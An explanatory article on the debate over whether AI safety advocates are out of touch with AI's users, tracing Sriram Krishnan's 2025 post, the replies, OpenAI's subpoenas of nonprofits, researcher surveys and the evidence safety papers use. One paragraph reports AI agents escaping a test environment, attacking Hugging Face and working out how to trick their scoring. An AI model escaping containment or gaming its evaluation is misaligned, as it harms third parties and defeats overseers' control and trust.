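# The charge that AI safety advocates are out of touch with the businesses and people who use AI

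## What was said, by whom, and to whom

AI safety advocates are people and groups that do research or campaign to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from the most capable systems. Some investors, technology executives and government officials argue that these advocates have little contact with the businesses that sell and adopt AI or with the people who use it, and that policymakers should therefore give their warnings less weight. Advocates reply that their concerns do not depend on such contact, that they have more of it than critics suppose, or that the public's views are closer to theirs than to the critics'.

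The charge took its best-known form in October 2025, when Sriram Krishnan, then the White House senior policy adviser on AI, urged AI safety organisations in a social media post to talk to people "using, selling, adopting AI in their homes and organizations". He asked how often they were talking to these people. The journalist Zeff (2025) used the words "out of touch" to summarise the post in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Krishnan had come to government from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he opened a London office to invest in AI and cryptocurrency, according to the Milken Institute's short biography, *Sriram Krishnan*.

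Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the post at length in *AI #138 Part 2*, an instalment of his newsletter from that month, and the question about users is one item in a longer list. Krishnan acknowledged that the organisations had smart people, many of them his friends, doing good technical work. But he thought the organisations lacked humility about their own biases and hired from too narrow a range of opinion, and that this tainted the work. He asked how many of their employees had a "p(doom)" below 10%, using the slang term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity. He also asked why most people who forecast the arrival of powerful AI were funded by organisations such as Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and whether safety groups ever engaged with three sceptics: the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic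 of alarm about AI. He concluded that policy work is hard to trust when it has an ideology behind it.

He also imagined someone in 1997 running a "bio risk uplift study" (a test of how much a tool helps a person make a biological weapon) on Google's early search algorithm, declaring search a threat to mankind, and handing the technology to America's adversaries.

These are separate complaints. A safety group could interview business customers every week and still employ nobody with a low p(doom), or it could take all its money from one foundation and still know AI's users very well.

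The people Krishnan pointed to also fall into different groups. Those who sell AI include developers, the organisations that build an AI model or system. A deployer is an organisation that adopts AI in its own work or services, such as a hospital that uses a program to draft its clinical notes. Users are the people who operate the system, at work or privately. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish adoption, the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, from diffusion, the wider social process through which adoption grows. They argue that diffusion is slow where safety is critical. Everyone on Krishnan's list has already accepted AI. The list omits third parties, who are affected by an AI system they never chose to build, deploy or use, such as a job applicant whose CV a program rejects.

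### The replies to Krishnan

Mowshowitz, who thinks highly capable AI could kill everyone, disagreed with much of the post but presented it as an example of a better way to argue. He accepted that a narrow range of opinion was a problem for advocacy and forecasting, but thought it was less of a problem for technical work, where it mostly affected the choice of topics. He said many safety researchers are software engineers who use AI all day and talk to others who do, so they are already in contact with one kind of user. He thought researchers whose studies or interventions depend on how people use AI now should talk to users more, "perhaps a lot more", but he saw less to ask anyone about when the research concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

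He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given Narayanan, one of the named sceptics, $863,143 to develop a benchmark of AI's ability to do AI research, and that Kapoor, another, had hosted a panel at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, debating the next year of progress with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He declined to engage with Weiss-Blatt, saying she argued in bad faith. The grant and the panel are evidence of some contact with sceptics, but the grant doesn't show whether any safety organisation changed its mind as a result.

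Mowshowitz replied to the search-engine comparison that almost nobody raised such alarms about search or microprocessors, while quite a lot of people have raised them about AI, some long before the technology arrived. This shows that informed people reacted differently to AI, but not that the people now alarmed are right, and Krishnan's worry was that those people had selected one another.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, conceded more. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, he agreed that parts of the safety field had fixed too firmly on very short timelines and very high p(doom)s, that forecasting had probably drawn on too narrow a set of expertise, and that safety groups' lobbying had real influence, particularly on the Biden administration. He rejected the idea that safety people resented losing power, and said they were afraid of the technology. He thought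 the honest disagreement was between those who expect AI to remain a "normal technology" and those who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Someone who expects a normal technology will naturally treat today's customers as the best source of evidence, while someone who expects superintelligence will think those customers have seen only an early stage of AI.

In Mowshowitz's account of the exchange, nobody said how often any safety organisation meets deployers or users, although Krishnan had asked for something like a number.

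### The week around the post

Krishnan joined an argument that was already some days old. On 13 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a speech he had given at The Curve. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) described current AI as "a real and mysterious creature" that its makers grow more than they design. His reasons were that Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of recognising its own situation during tests, and that AI tools were already writing useful pieces of the software developers use to build the next models. He called himself an optimist about the technology and also "deeply afraid".

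The last part of the speech bears on this dispute, but it drew far less attention. Clark told his audience, which he counted among the "elites", to spend less time persuading people of particular dangers and more time hearing what worried them. He named labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He recalled that a relative of his wife's, a schoolteacher, had dreamt of being stuck in traffic behind a stationary robot car, honking and screaming but unable to do anything. She is a third party in the sense above. So one of Anthropic's founders had told safety-minded people to listen more to people outside their circle shortly before Krishnan did, though Krishnan had in mind people who had taken AI up and Clark meant people who might have to live with it.

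David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar, replied to Clark the next day that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a regulated company or industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. As Zeff noted, Anthropic was the only major developer to endorse SB 53, the California law of September 2025 that makes large AI companies report on safety. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sincere and the divide philosophical.

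Clark's reply to Sacks was conciliatory and appealed to Anthropic's experience with its customers. He wrote that Anthropic served more than 300,000 businesses and had learned from start-ups that simple rules would help them, as long as a size threshold exempted small firms. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side and that Amodei rebutted Sacks while aligning himself with Vice President JD Vance's call for beneficial AI.

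OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was in a separate dispute at the time. Since August it had been sending subpoenas, legal orders to produce documents or testimony, to nonprofits that criticised its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Elon Musk, who helped launch OpenAI in 2015 and now owns a competitor, was suing over the same plan. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), he claims that OpenAI betrayed its founding mission as a public charity; OpenAI calls the suit baseless harassment. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates the public row to the weekend before Sacks's post, when Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the nonprofit Encode, accused OpenAI on X of legal intimidation. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) then reported that at least seven nonprofits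 had received subpoenas.

OpenAI's demands went well beyond Musk. Field (2025) found in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that many of the subpoenas asked for every source of funding a group had ever had and for all its documents about OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI also asked Encode, which had a staff of three and had helped pass SB 53, for its communications about that law. The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee and less than $75,000 in income the year before, received a 15-page subpoena, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, received another addressed to him.

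Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief in the Musk case opposing the restructuring, and that when several other groups also opposed it, the company wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reports him saying that the subpoena was not a separate lawsuit against Encode and that using a sheriff to serve papers is standard procedure. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to harmonise it with other standards, but Zeff and Field both report that the company fought the bill.

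The nonprofits denied the Musk connection. Johnston said in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* that his group had described Musk's own AI company as so badly run that it made OpenAI look saintly. He also said that insurers had since refused him cover. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told Field that her staff had told OpenAI months earlier that they had no relationship with Musk, and she called the subpoena a "fishing expedition". A judge in the case had said in August that the court was reconsidering its permission for this line of discovery because of how much OpenAI was trying to push through it. Inside OpenAI, the head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk but not for the request about SB 53, which had nothing to do with who paid for Musk's lawsuit. Many nonprofit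 leaders who spoke to Zeff that week asked him not to name them because they feared retaliation.

Kwon's suspicion concerned money and coordination, so it doesn't depend on how much contact these groups have with the businesses and people who use AI. Zeff reported Kwon's post together with those of Sacks and Krishnan, and a reader could easily take "out of touch", "self-interested" and "secretly funded" for one accusation.

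### Earlier and later versions

The charge is older than Krishnan's post, and it has changed. In 2023 the main claim was that the fear was irrational. Marc Andreessen's essay for a16z, the firm where Krishnan was then a partner, described "a full-blown moral panic" about AI and said various actors were already using it to demand new policy. In February 2025 Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that he also suggested AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Sacks made the same accusation eight months later. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Sacks had already joined the argument against "doomers" by August 2025, taking the position that humans remain in control.

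In November 2025 he went further, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars from effective altruist donors had manufactured public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good, and part of it gives priority to risks from AI. His claim fits awkwardly with Krishnan's complaint, because people who never meet the public are unlikely to have shaped its opinion, though they could have done so by broadcasting without listening.

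Krishnan left his post at the end of June 2026, as he had said he would (Reuters, *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*, 2026), though a profile by the watchdog Revolving Door Project cites Sacks as saying that Krishnan would stay on as an outside adviser. His position on regulation had not softened. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* reports that in July he ruled out formal licensing, saying "There will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines before they go on sale. Platformer, however, whose columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, described an administration reconsidering its dismissal of AI fears because of a new frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time.

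Sacks and Amodei clashed again in August 2026. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Amodei accepted that most people think badly of AI and called this a serious problem, but denied that warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause. He blamed decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. Ma (2026) treated the statement as an admission in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. Sacks retorted that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for their queues. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) answered that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

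### Different critics, different advocates

The people who make the charge want different things. Venture investors hold stakes in many young companies and lose money when those companies bear compliance costs, which is why Sacks, an investor before he was an official, talks so much about start-ups when he discusses state laws. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell to cautious and incautious developers alike, and gain from high sales volume and open export markets. Officials care about national standing. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Krishnan said "the metric is market share" for winning that race, meaning that most of the world should run on American chips, models and applications. OpenAI's policy staff wanted uniform federal rules in place of state ones. A small business with a chatbot on its website probably cares more about whether it works and who pays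 when it gives a customer a wrong answer. No such business took part in the October exchange, in which officials, investors and executives, including Clark, spoke about small firms.

The targets differ as well. Krishnan was addressing organisations with technical staff, meaning safety researchers who test models, forecast their progress or look for ways to control them. Kwon's subpoenas went mostly to campaigners and watchdogs, and one went to the San Francisco Foundation, a philanthropy whose interest was in OpenAI's charitable assets. Campaigners have to reach the public to do their job, though that doesn't mean they consult it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays popular video makers to cover the dangers of AI. ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn little more than 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, compared with 1.6 million for a single paid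 collaboration.

AI ethics researchers are another group that critics often lump in with the rest. They study harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. They have their own quarrel with safety advocates, and Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned that they too had complained about the safety field's influence in Washington. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, finds it odd that the "tech right", the technology investors and founders allied with Trump, mainly attacks safety advocates, who are perhaps its most pro-technology opponents. He attributes this partly to a feud inside Silicon Valley and partly to real mistakes, overreach and hasty political alliances on the safety side.

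Writers who want AI safety to succeed have also made a version of Krishnan's complaint. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field has traditionally shut the public out by design, preferring long blog posts and closed meetings with people in power. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a research community whose members can train, get funding and publish without ever leaving it. Neither argument depends on any investor's interests, so pointing to Krishnan's motives is not enough to answer the complaint.

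Anthropic is on both sides of this dispute, because it builds and sells frontier models and also warns about them. It backed SB 53 and, by Mowshowitz's account, lobbied against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Sacks treats the company as the chief source of alarm. Campaigners who want development to stop regard it as part of the industry. Holly Elmore of PauseAI says that every employee of a frontier company should quit. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere but calls its position hypocritical, because a safety-minded developer makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. Anthropic's 300,000 business customers give it the kind of contact that Krishnan said was missing, on a scale no nonprofit could match. They are also the source of its revenue, and when Clark cited them, he was reporting what his company had learned from its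 own customers about rules it already favoured.

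## The argument that safety advocates are out of touch

Krishnan's post of October 2025 consisted largely of questions, and he left his readers to supply the reasoning that joins them. As an argument about policy it needs four steps:

1. AI safety advocates have little contact with the people and organisations that deploy and use AI.
2. People need that contact to judge the risks of AI and the cost of measures against them.
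3. So the advocates' judgement on both is unreliable.
4. So policymakers should give the advocates less weight, and give more to people who have the contact.

### From little contact to less weight

Many safety researchers use AI themselves, as Mowshowitz told Krishnan, so the better claim is that they belong to a small community whose members mainly listen to one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the nonprofits that dominate the field "a small world". Two of the alarmed experts it quotes are married to each other: Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board. In *The Flood*, Leicht counted only a handful of safety advocacy organisations in Washington in July 2026 and thought one narrow strand of tactical thinking dominated them. But a small community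 can still deal often with outsiders, and neither writer counted how many meetings its members had with hospitals or shops. "Contact" is also a loose word, because researchers can learn how people use AI from customer data, incident reports or interviews without selling anything.

Some critics even complain that advocates pay the public too much attention. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, objects to organisations that survey people to find which messages will turn them against AI. He cites a study by a British group in which warnings of extinction largely failed to persuade, while warnings about warfare and the environment did better.

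The argument that safety advocates need contact with AI users is strongest when it concerns the burdens of safety measures. If a vendor withdraws the program that drafts a hospital's clinical notes, the staff know how the loss affected their work, while an outsider who doesn't ask them can miss it entirely. The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, has argued that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model, according to the summary in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. That may well be right, but the figure covers what developers pay and leaves out whatever users lose when a model arrives late or refuses a harmless request.

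Contact with users helps much less with some of the risks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to work out how the test scored them and how to trick it. No customer was using those agents, so interviews with customers would have revealed nothing about them. Many of the risks that most worry safety advocates could also begin inside a developer's own computers. Contact matters more for harms such as mistakes in a patient's record,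 which may only appear once people rely on a system.

A group whose members recruit and read one another can all make the same mistake without noticing, so its judgement may be unreliable. That is a serious worry, but track records offer a partial check. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts of AI progress, including his own, against 18 months of events. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic.

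This counts against the idea that people far from the technology judge it more soberly. It doesn't show which kind of contact helps, because company leaders have contact with both the newest models and customers. Someone who is right about how fast AI improves can still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

Another way to test the charge is to see whether a wider group of experts is also alarmed. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries that MIT researchers convened in late 2025. Members came from industry, government and civil society as well as universities, and two worked for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which deploys AI. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The researchers set a fairly low bar for "catastrophe", since losses above US$100 billion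 were enough, but the wider group was still worried. Its members disagreed about which risks worried them most. When they named their three main concerns, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

The argument's last step is that policymakers should give safety advocates less weight because their judgement is unreliable. A practical defence is that officials have little time and can't check technical arguments themselves, so they have to rely on signs of reliability such as experience. But discounting one group doesn't make another more reliable. Knowing whether a chatbot saves her time gives a shop owner no special insight into whether next year's model could help someone make a pathogen.

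People who use AI may also not say what the critics expect. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. An official who took Krishnan's advice and listened more to users might become more worried. It would make more sense to weigh each group's views by how well placed it is to answer a given question, so that the advocates' views would count for less on some questions but not on others.

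### Four meanings of "out of touch"

The phrase also covers at least four different faults. Advocates might not know how people actually use AI. They might worry about the wrong harms, or fail to see what other people would lose because of their precautions. Or they might lack a mandate to speak or decide for the people affected by AI, none of whom asked them to. A critic can easily prove one of these faults and then talk as if they had proved all four.

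Safety advocates can be out of touch in one way but not in others. For example, a hypothetical virologist who advises a health ministry on engineered diseases may know little about how AI is used in practice, never having watched anyone use a chatbot at work. She can still rank the dangers sensibly, consider what restrictions would cost laboratories, and have been appointed by an elected minister.

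An advocate can be out of touch in one way but not in others. A former call-centre manager might win a seat in a state legislature after promising to regulate AI. He knows the tools, has a mandate and has costed his bill carefully, but his priorities are wrong, because the bill deals with a remote danger while his constituents lose their savings to AI-assisted fraud. An officer elected by a nurses' union to deal with AI on the wards might work with it every day and pick the right harms to fight, but never ask what patients would lose if the hospital switched the system off. A consultant who has installed AI in fifty firms might understand both its dangers and what would be lost by avoiding them, but write to Congress on behalf of small business when no small business has asked him to.

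Critics of the real advocates emphasize different faults from this list. Ng's main complaint is about the harm that exaggerated fear can do. He compares AI to nuclear power, where in his account oil companies spread exaggerated fear that held back new plants, and millions of people died early from the air pollution of other energy sources. An advocate who knew everything about how offices use AI could still make that mistake. But the comparison assumes that people are also exaggerating the danger of AI, which is the point in dispute.

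The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* is a hostile piece that rests almost entirely on safety advocates' lack of a mandate. Its author grants that most advocates sincerely believe their warnings but objects that they want people like themselves to be in charge. That may be a good reason to deny them power, but, as with unelected seismologists, it has no bearing on whether they are right.

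### Two hard cases, and the critics themselves

A safety engineer at an AI developer may read usage data all day and never meet a customer. She can see what millions of people ask for, where the model refuses, and which accounts keep asking about poisons, but not what happens after the model responds. A nurse who pastes the model's summary into a patient's record may leave the same log as a nurse who deletes it. Once a clinic gives up on the product, it produces no more logs for her to read.

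A hospital manager who sees patients every day but cannot inspect the AI model knows whether the model's notes save his doctors an hour and whether a wrong dose has reached a chart. He can't tell whether the error came from the model, the vendor's software or a tired doctor, or whether last week's update changed anything. He also learns little about very rare failures from months without trouble.

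The manager meets Krishnan's standard and the engineer doesn't, because she talks to nobody who uses, sells or adopts AI. That result is strange if the official wants to know when a developer should halt a training run, since the engineer knows something about that and the manager knows almost nothing. If the official wants to know how much notice a vendor should give before withdrawing a product, the manager is the right person to ask, though neither of them has a mandate from the patients.

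Some of the critics are also distant from the people who use AI. Venture investors spend their days with people who build and sell it, but those people want their money, and an investor has little reason to meet a job applicant whose CV a program rejected. Narayanan, whom Krishnan wanted safety groups to engage with, teaches at Princeton. If distance from customers discredits an alarmed researcher, it should also discredit a professor who isn't alarmed. In an essay for their newsletter Normal Tech, he and Kapoor extend part of the criticism to everyone in the field, writing that people in AI "vastly overestimate how much the public cares about AI". They note that in Gallup's polls only about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem.

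Safety advocates could set their own test by asking how much time officials and investors have spent with unreleased frontier models. Most have probably spent very little. It would be fairer to expect everyone, advocate or critic, to be familiar with the evidence on the question they are discussing. Krishnan could accept that standard, but it would not single out the people he was criticising.

### Whether the warnings are a commercial strategy

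Sacks's accusation in October 2025 that Anthropic was spreading fear to capture its regulators concerns the company's motives, not its contact with people who use AI. The accusation spread in September 2026. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Within days Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development and new rules, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him almost at once. The former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger takes the danger seriously and declined to call the episode staged, but in *AI Could Be Dangerous* he found the sequence convenient for the industry's biggest companies. The broadcaster Erick Erickson went further in *The Resurgent Doomers*, arguing that Anthropic, burning cash on the way to a stock-market listing, wanted Washington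 to freeze its competitors in place before Meta's open-source models caught up. He also relayed a question from Sacks and Vice President Vance, who asked why someone who believes AI will end humanity would run an AI company.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, government could block training and release, and there would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The next day, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), on the conservative website Hot Air, replied that the outside auditors would come from a network tied to Anthropic by money and personal relationships. Under the proposal, however, government agencies would do the testing or license the organisations that did it, so Hot Air's suspicion would be justified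 only if those agencies chose badly.

In October 2026, Scott Alexander responded on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to claims that warnings about AI are meant to make the product sound powerful, distract people from present harms, or achieve regulatory capture. He called all three stories "clearly false". He argued that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried as those inside them, that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged schemes would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots.

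For the experts outside, Alexander relied partly on individuals. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and his fellow laureate Yoshua Bengio took up the cause that year. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions to speak out too, and in the thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the fear "is not a marketing stunt". But some prominent people disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company and isn't worried. Alexander therefore turned to a survey for a wider sample.

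### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

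For the widely quoted question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When the group pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 38% and 51% gave at least 10% in the previous round, depending on the wording.

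The obvious weakness is the response rate. When it was still 15%, a reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the email. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, maintains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Self-selection can go along with large differences in answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, and their mean answer was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The two groups differed in other ways too, and AI Impacts had invited people because of what they published, so the bias in its sample is probably much smaller, though nobody knows how small.

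The wording of the question also affects the answers. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. Answers that shift by 56 years with the phrasing are not measurements of a risk. Respondents also disagree widely with each other. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or below and another quarter at 25% or above, and he asks what a layperson is supposed to do with that.

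The survey is still good evidence for Alexander's purpose. Staff at frontier companies publish less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names, so they are probably underrepresented in the sample, and the worry it records can't be mainly theirs. The survey doesn't quite establish that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Alexander cites no matching figure for insiders.

The survey also does not show broad support among researchers for the advocates' programme. While 72% wanted more safety research, 34% felt most hopeful about faster development over the next five years and 34% about slower. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a smaller, newer poll from October 2026, in which almost 40% of 103 researchers favoured slowing development of the most advanced systems.

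The survey also bears on the charge that safety advocates have the wrong priorities. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that makes false information easier to spread, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, as their main concern. These results don't conflict, because someone can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry more from day to day about something else. They suggest that advocates who put loss of control first are in a minority among AI researchers, regardless of what businesses that use AI may think.

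### What remains of the capture charge

Alexander's evidence about the company leaders is harder to dismiss. Amodei was already debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had an AI business. Altman asked governments to regulate superhuman AI in February 2015. He co-founded OpenAI ten months later, so a determined cynic could say he was trying to help the company he planned to start, but that is difficult to say of Amodei.

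Kinzinger unintentionally gives some support to the claim that the plots are dumb. He blames much of the public backlash against data centres on two years of frightening talk from the industry, which is a lot of harm to accept for publicity. He also thinks the same talk signals to investors that they can't miss out, so it may have helped the industry attract investment even as it hurt its public standing.

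The question from Sacks and Vance also has an answer, though not everyone will like it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, told interviewers he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong instead invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

All this makes it very unlikely that the warnings are a pretence, but regulatory capture doesn't require one. A company can sincerely fear a technology and also favour the rules that suit it best. As Goble (2026) writes in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, "a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist". She would look at the rules themselves and ask who could afford to comply with them.

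It also matters how independent the inspectors are. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and reported in November that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, judged by test scores. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. As Mother Jones observed, METR gets such access only because company policy allows it, which leaves it far less independent than bank examiners. *What just happened?*, an essay from within the safety community, concedes that the community was unwilling to criticise the companies until recently. The worry that safety researchers are too close to developers is more plausible than the idea of a plot. It is also compatible with Krishnan's view that they are too far from users, since time spent in a developer's offices is time not spent in hospitals or other places where people use AI.

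### Whether the warnings are sincere and wrong

In Normal Tech, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the warnings of extinction as "sincere but simply wrong", a simpler possibility that they think people have overlooked while arguing about motives. They write that people argue over whether those raising the alarm are good or evil geniuses, and assume that they are geniuses. They also describe the warnings as bad for AI safety.

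They agree with the advocates that governments badly underinvest in protection against catastrophes, and they credit the safety and effective altruist communities for pressing the point. Their main example is pandemics. A 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person per year, but governments ignored most such advice before and after COVID. They consider preparation for cyberattacks even worse. They also think Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents taking over the internet is somewhat exaggerated but deserves study.

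Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the advocates about what AI adds. They hold that it amplifies existing risks, so the remedy is to strengthen society's defences, such as public health and network security. They reject the arguments that AI threatens human extinction, and they object when people treat biological risk as a problem to solve through alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the right goals. They also say the dramatic warnings draw attention away from better-founded ones. The attack on Hugging Face produced a few headlines, while Coxon's resignation, with its talk of human extinction, produced far more. An advocate could answer that Coxon got people to listen at last. Neither side has shown whether those people then support better pandemic defences or only become frightened.

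Safety advocates' warnings could be right or wrong regardless of whom the advocates meet. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how AI causes harm, the warnings would be mistaken even if they came from someone who had spent twenty years on hospital wards.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published by their AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) take the objection further. They complain that critics who say their work will destroy the world offer no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites them. As their title indicates, they think no evidence could count against the stories. If they are right, more conversations with users couldn't settle the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of the advocates' claims and try to rebut others individually, so they evidently think at least part of the case can be tested.

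## Whether safety research studies AI systems in use

Nobody in the October 2025 exchange said how often AI safety researchers meet the people who deploy or use AI. The researchers' papers are easier to count and check. Researchers normally state in a paper where their evidence came from, such as a test run on a model, people trying out a program, or the records of a system already used in a clinic. If safety researchers had little contact with AI in use, we would expect them to publish little post-deployment research, meaning research on how AI systems behave and affect people once they are in use. That inference is loose, since a researcher can spend months with nurses and then publish purely theoretical work, or study a million chat logs without meeting any users.

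### What safety papers use as evidence

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,182 as safety papers and 4,226 as ethics papers. Both are critics of the safety field. Their subject is anti-Black racism, which they argue AI safety ignores, and they looked at methods because other researchers have documented harm to Black people largely through audits, studies of participants and records of deployed systems. They said in advance that their expectation would fail if safety papers used such evidence about as often as ethics papers did. The rates turned out to be far apart:

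| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

One paper can count in several rows. Over six years, about 17 safety papers drew on a deployed system and about nine drew on an audit. The count for ethics papers was a little over 200 in each category.

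Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers fall into three subjects. Interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, accounts for 35%. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, accounts for 19%, and training models to behave as intended for 18%. Researchers can trace how a model stores a concept without studying users, so a low rate of user studies is not always a fault. It is harder to excuse in red-teaming and training, which grew along with chatbots and concern how products behave toward their users. Silva and Oduro mention several papers which found that filters for toxic language, and one kind of safety training, harmed speakers of African American English. Those papers looked at whom a safety measure affected, but they were presented as ethics research, so they don't appear in the safety column.

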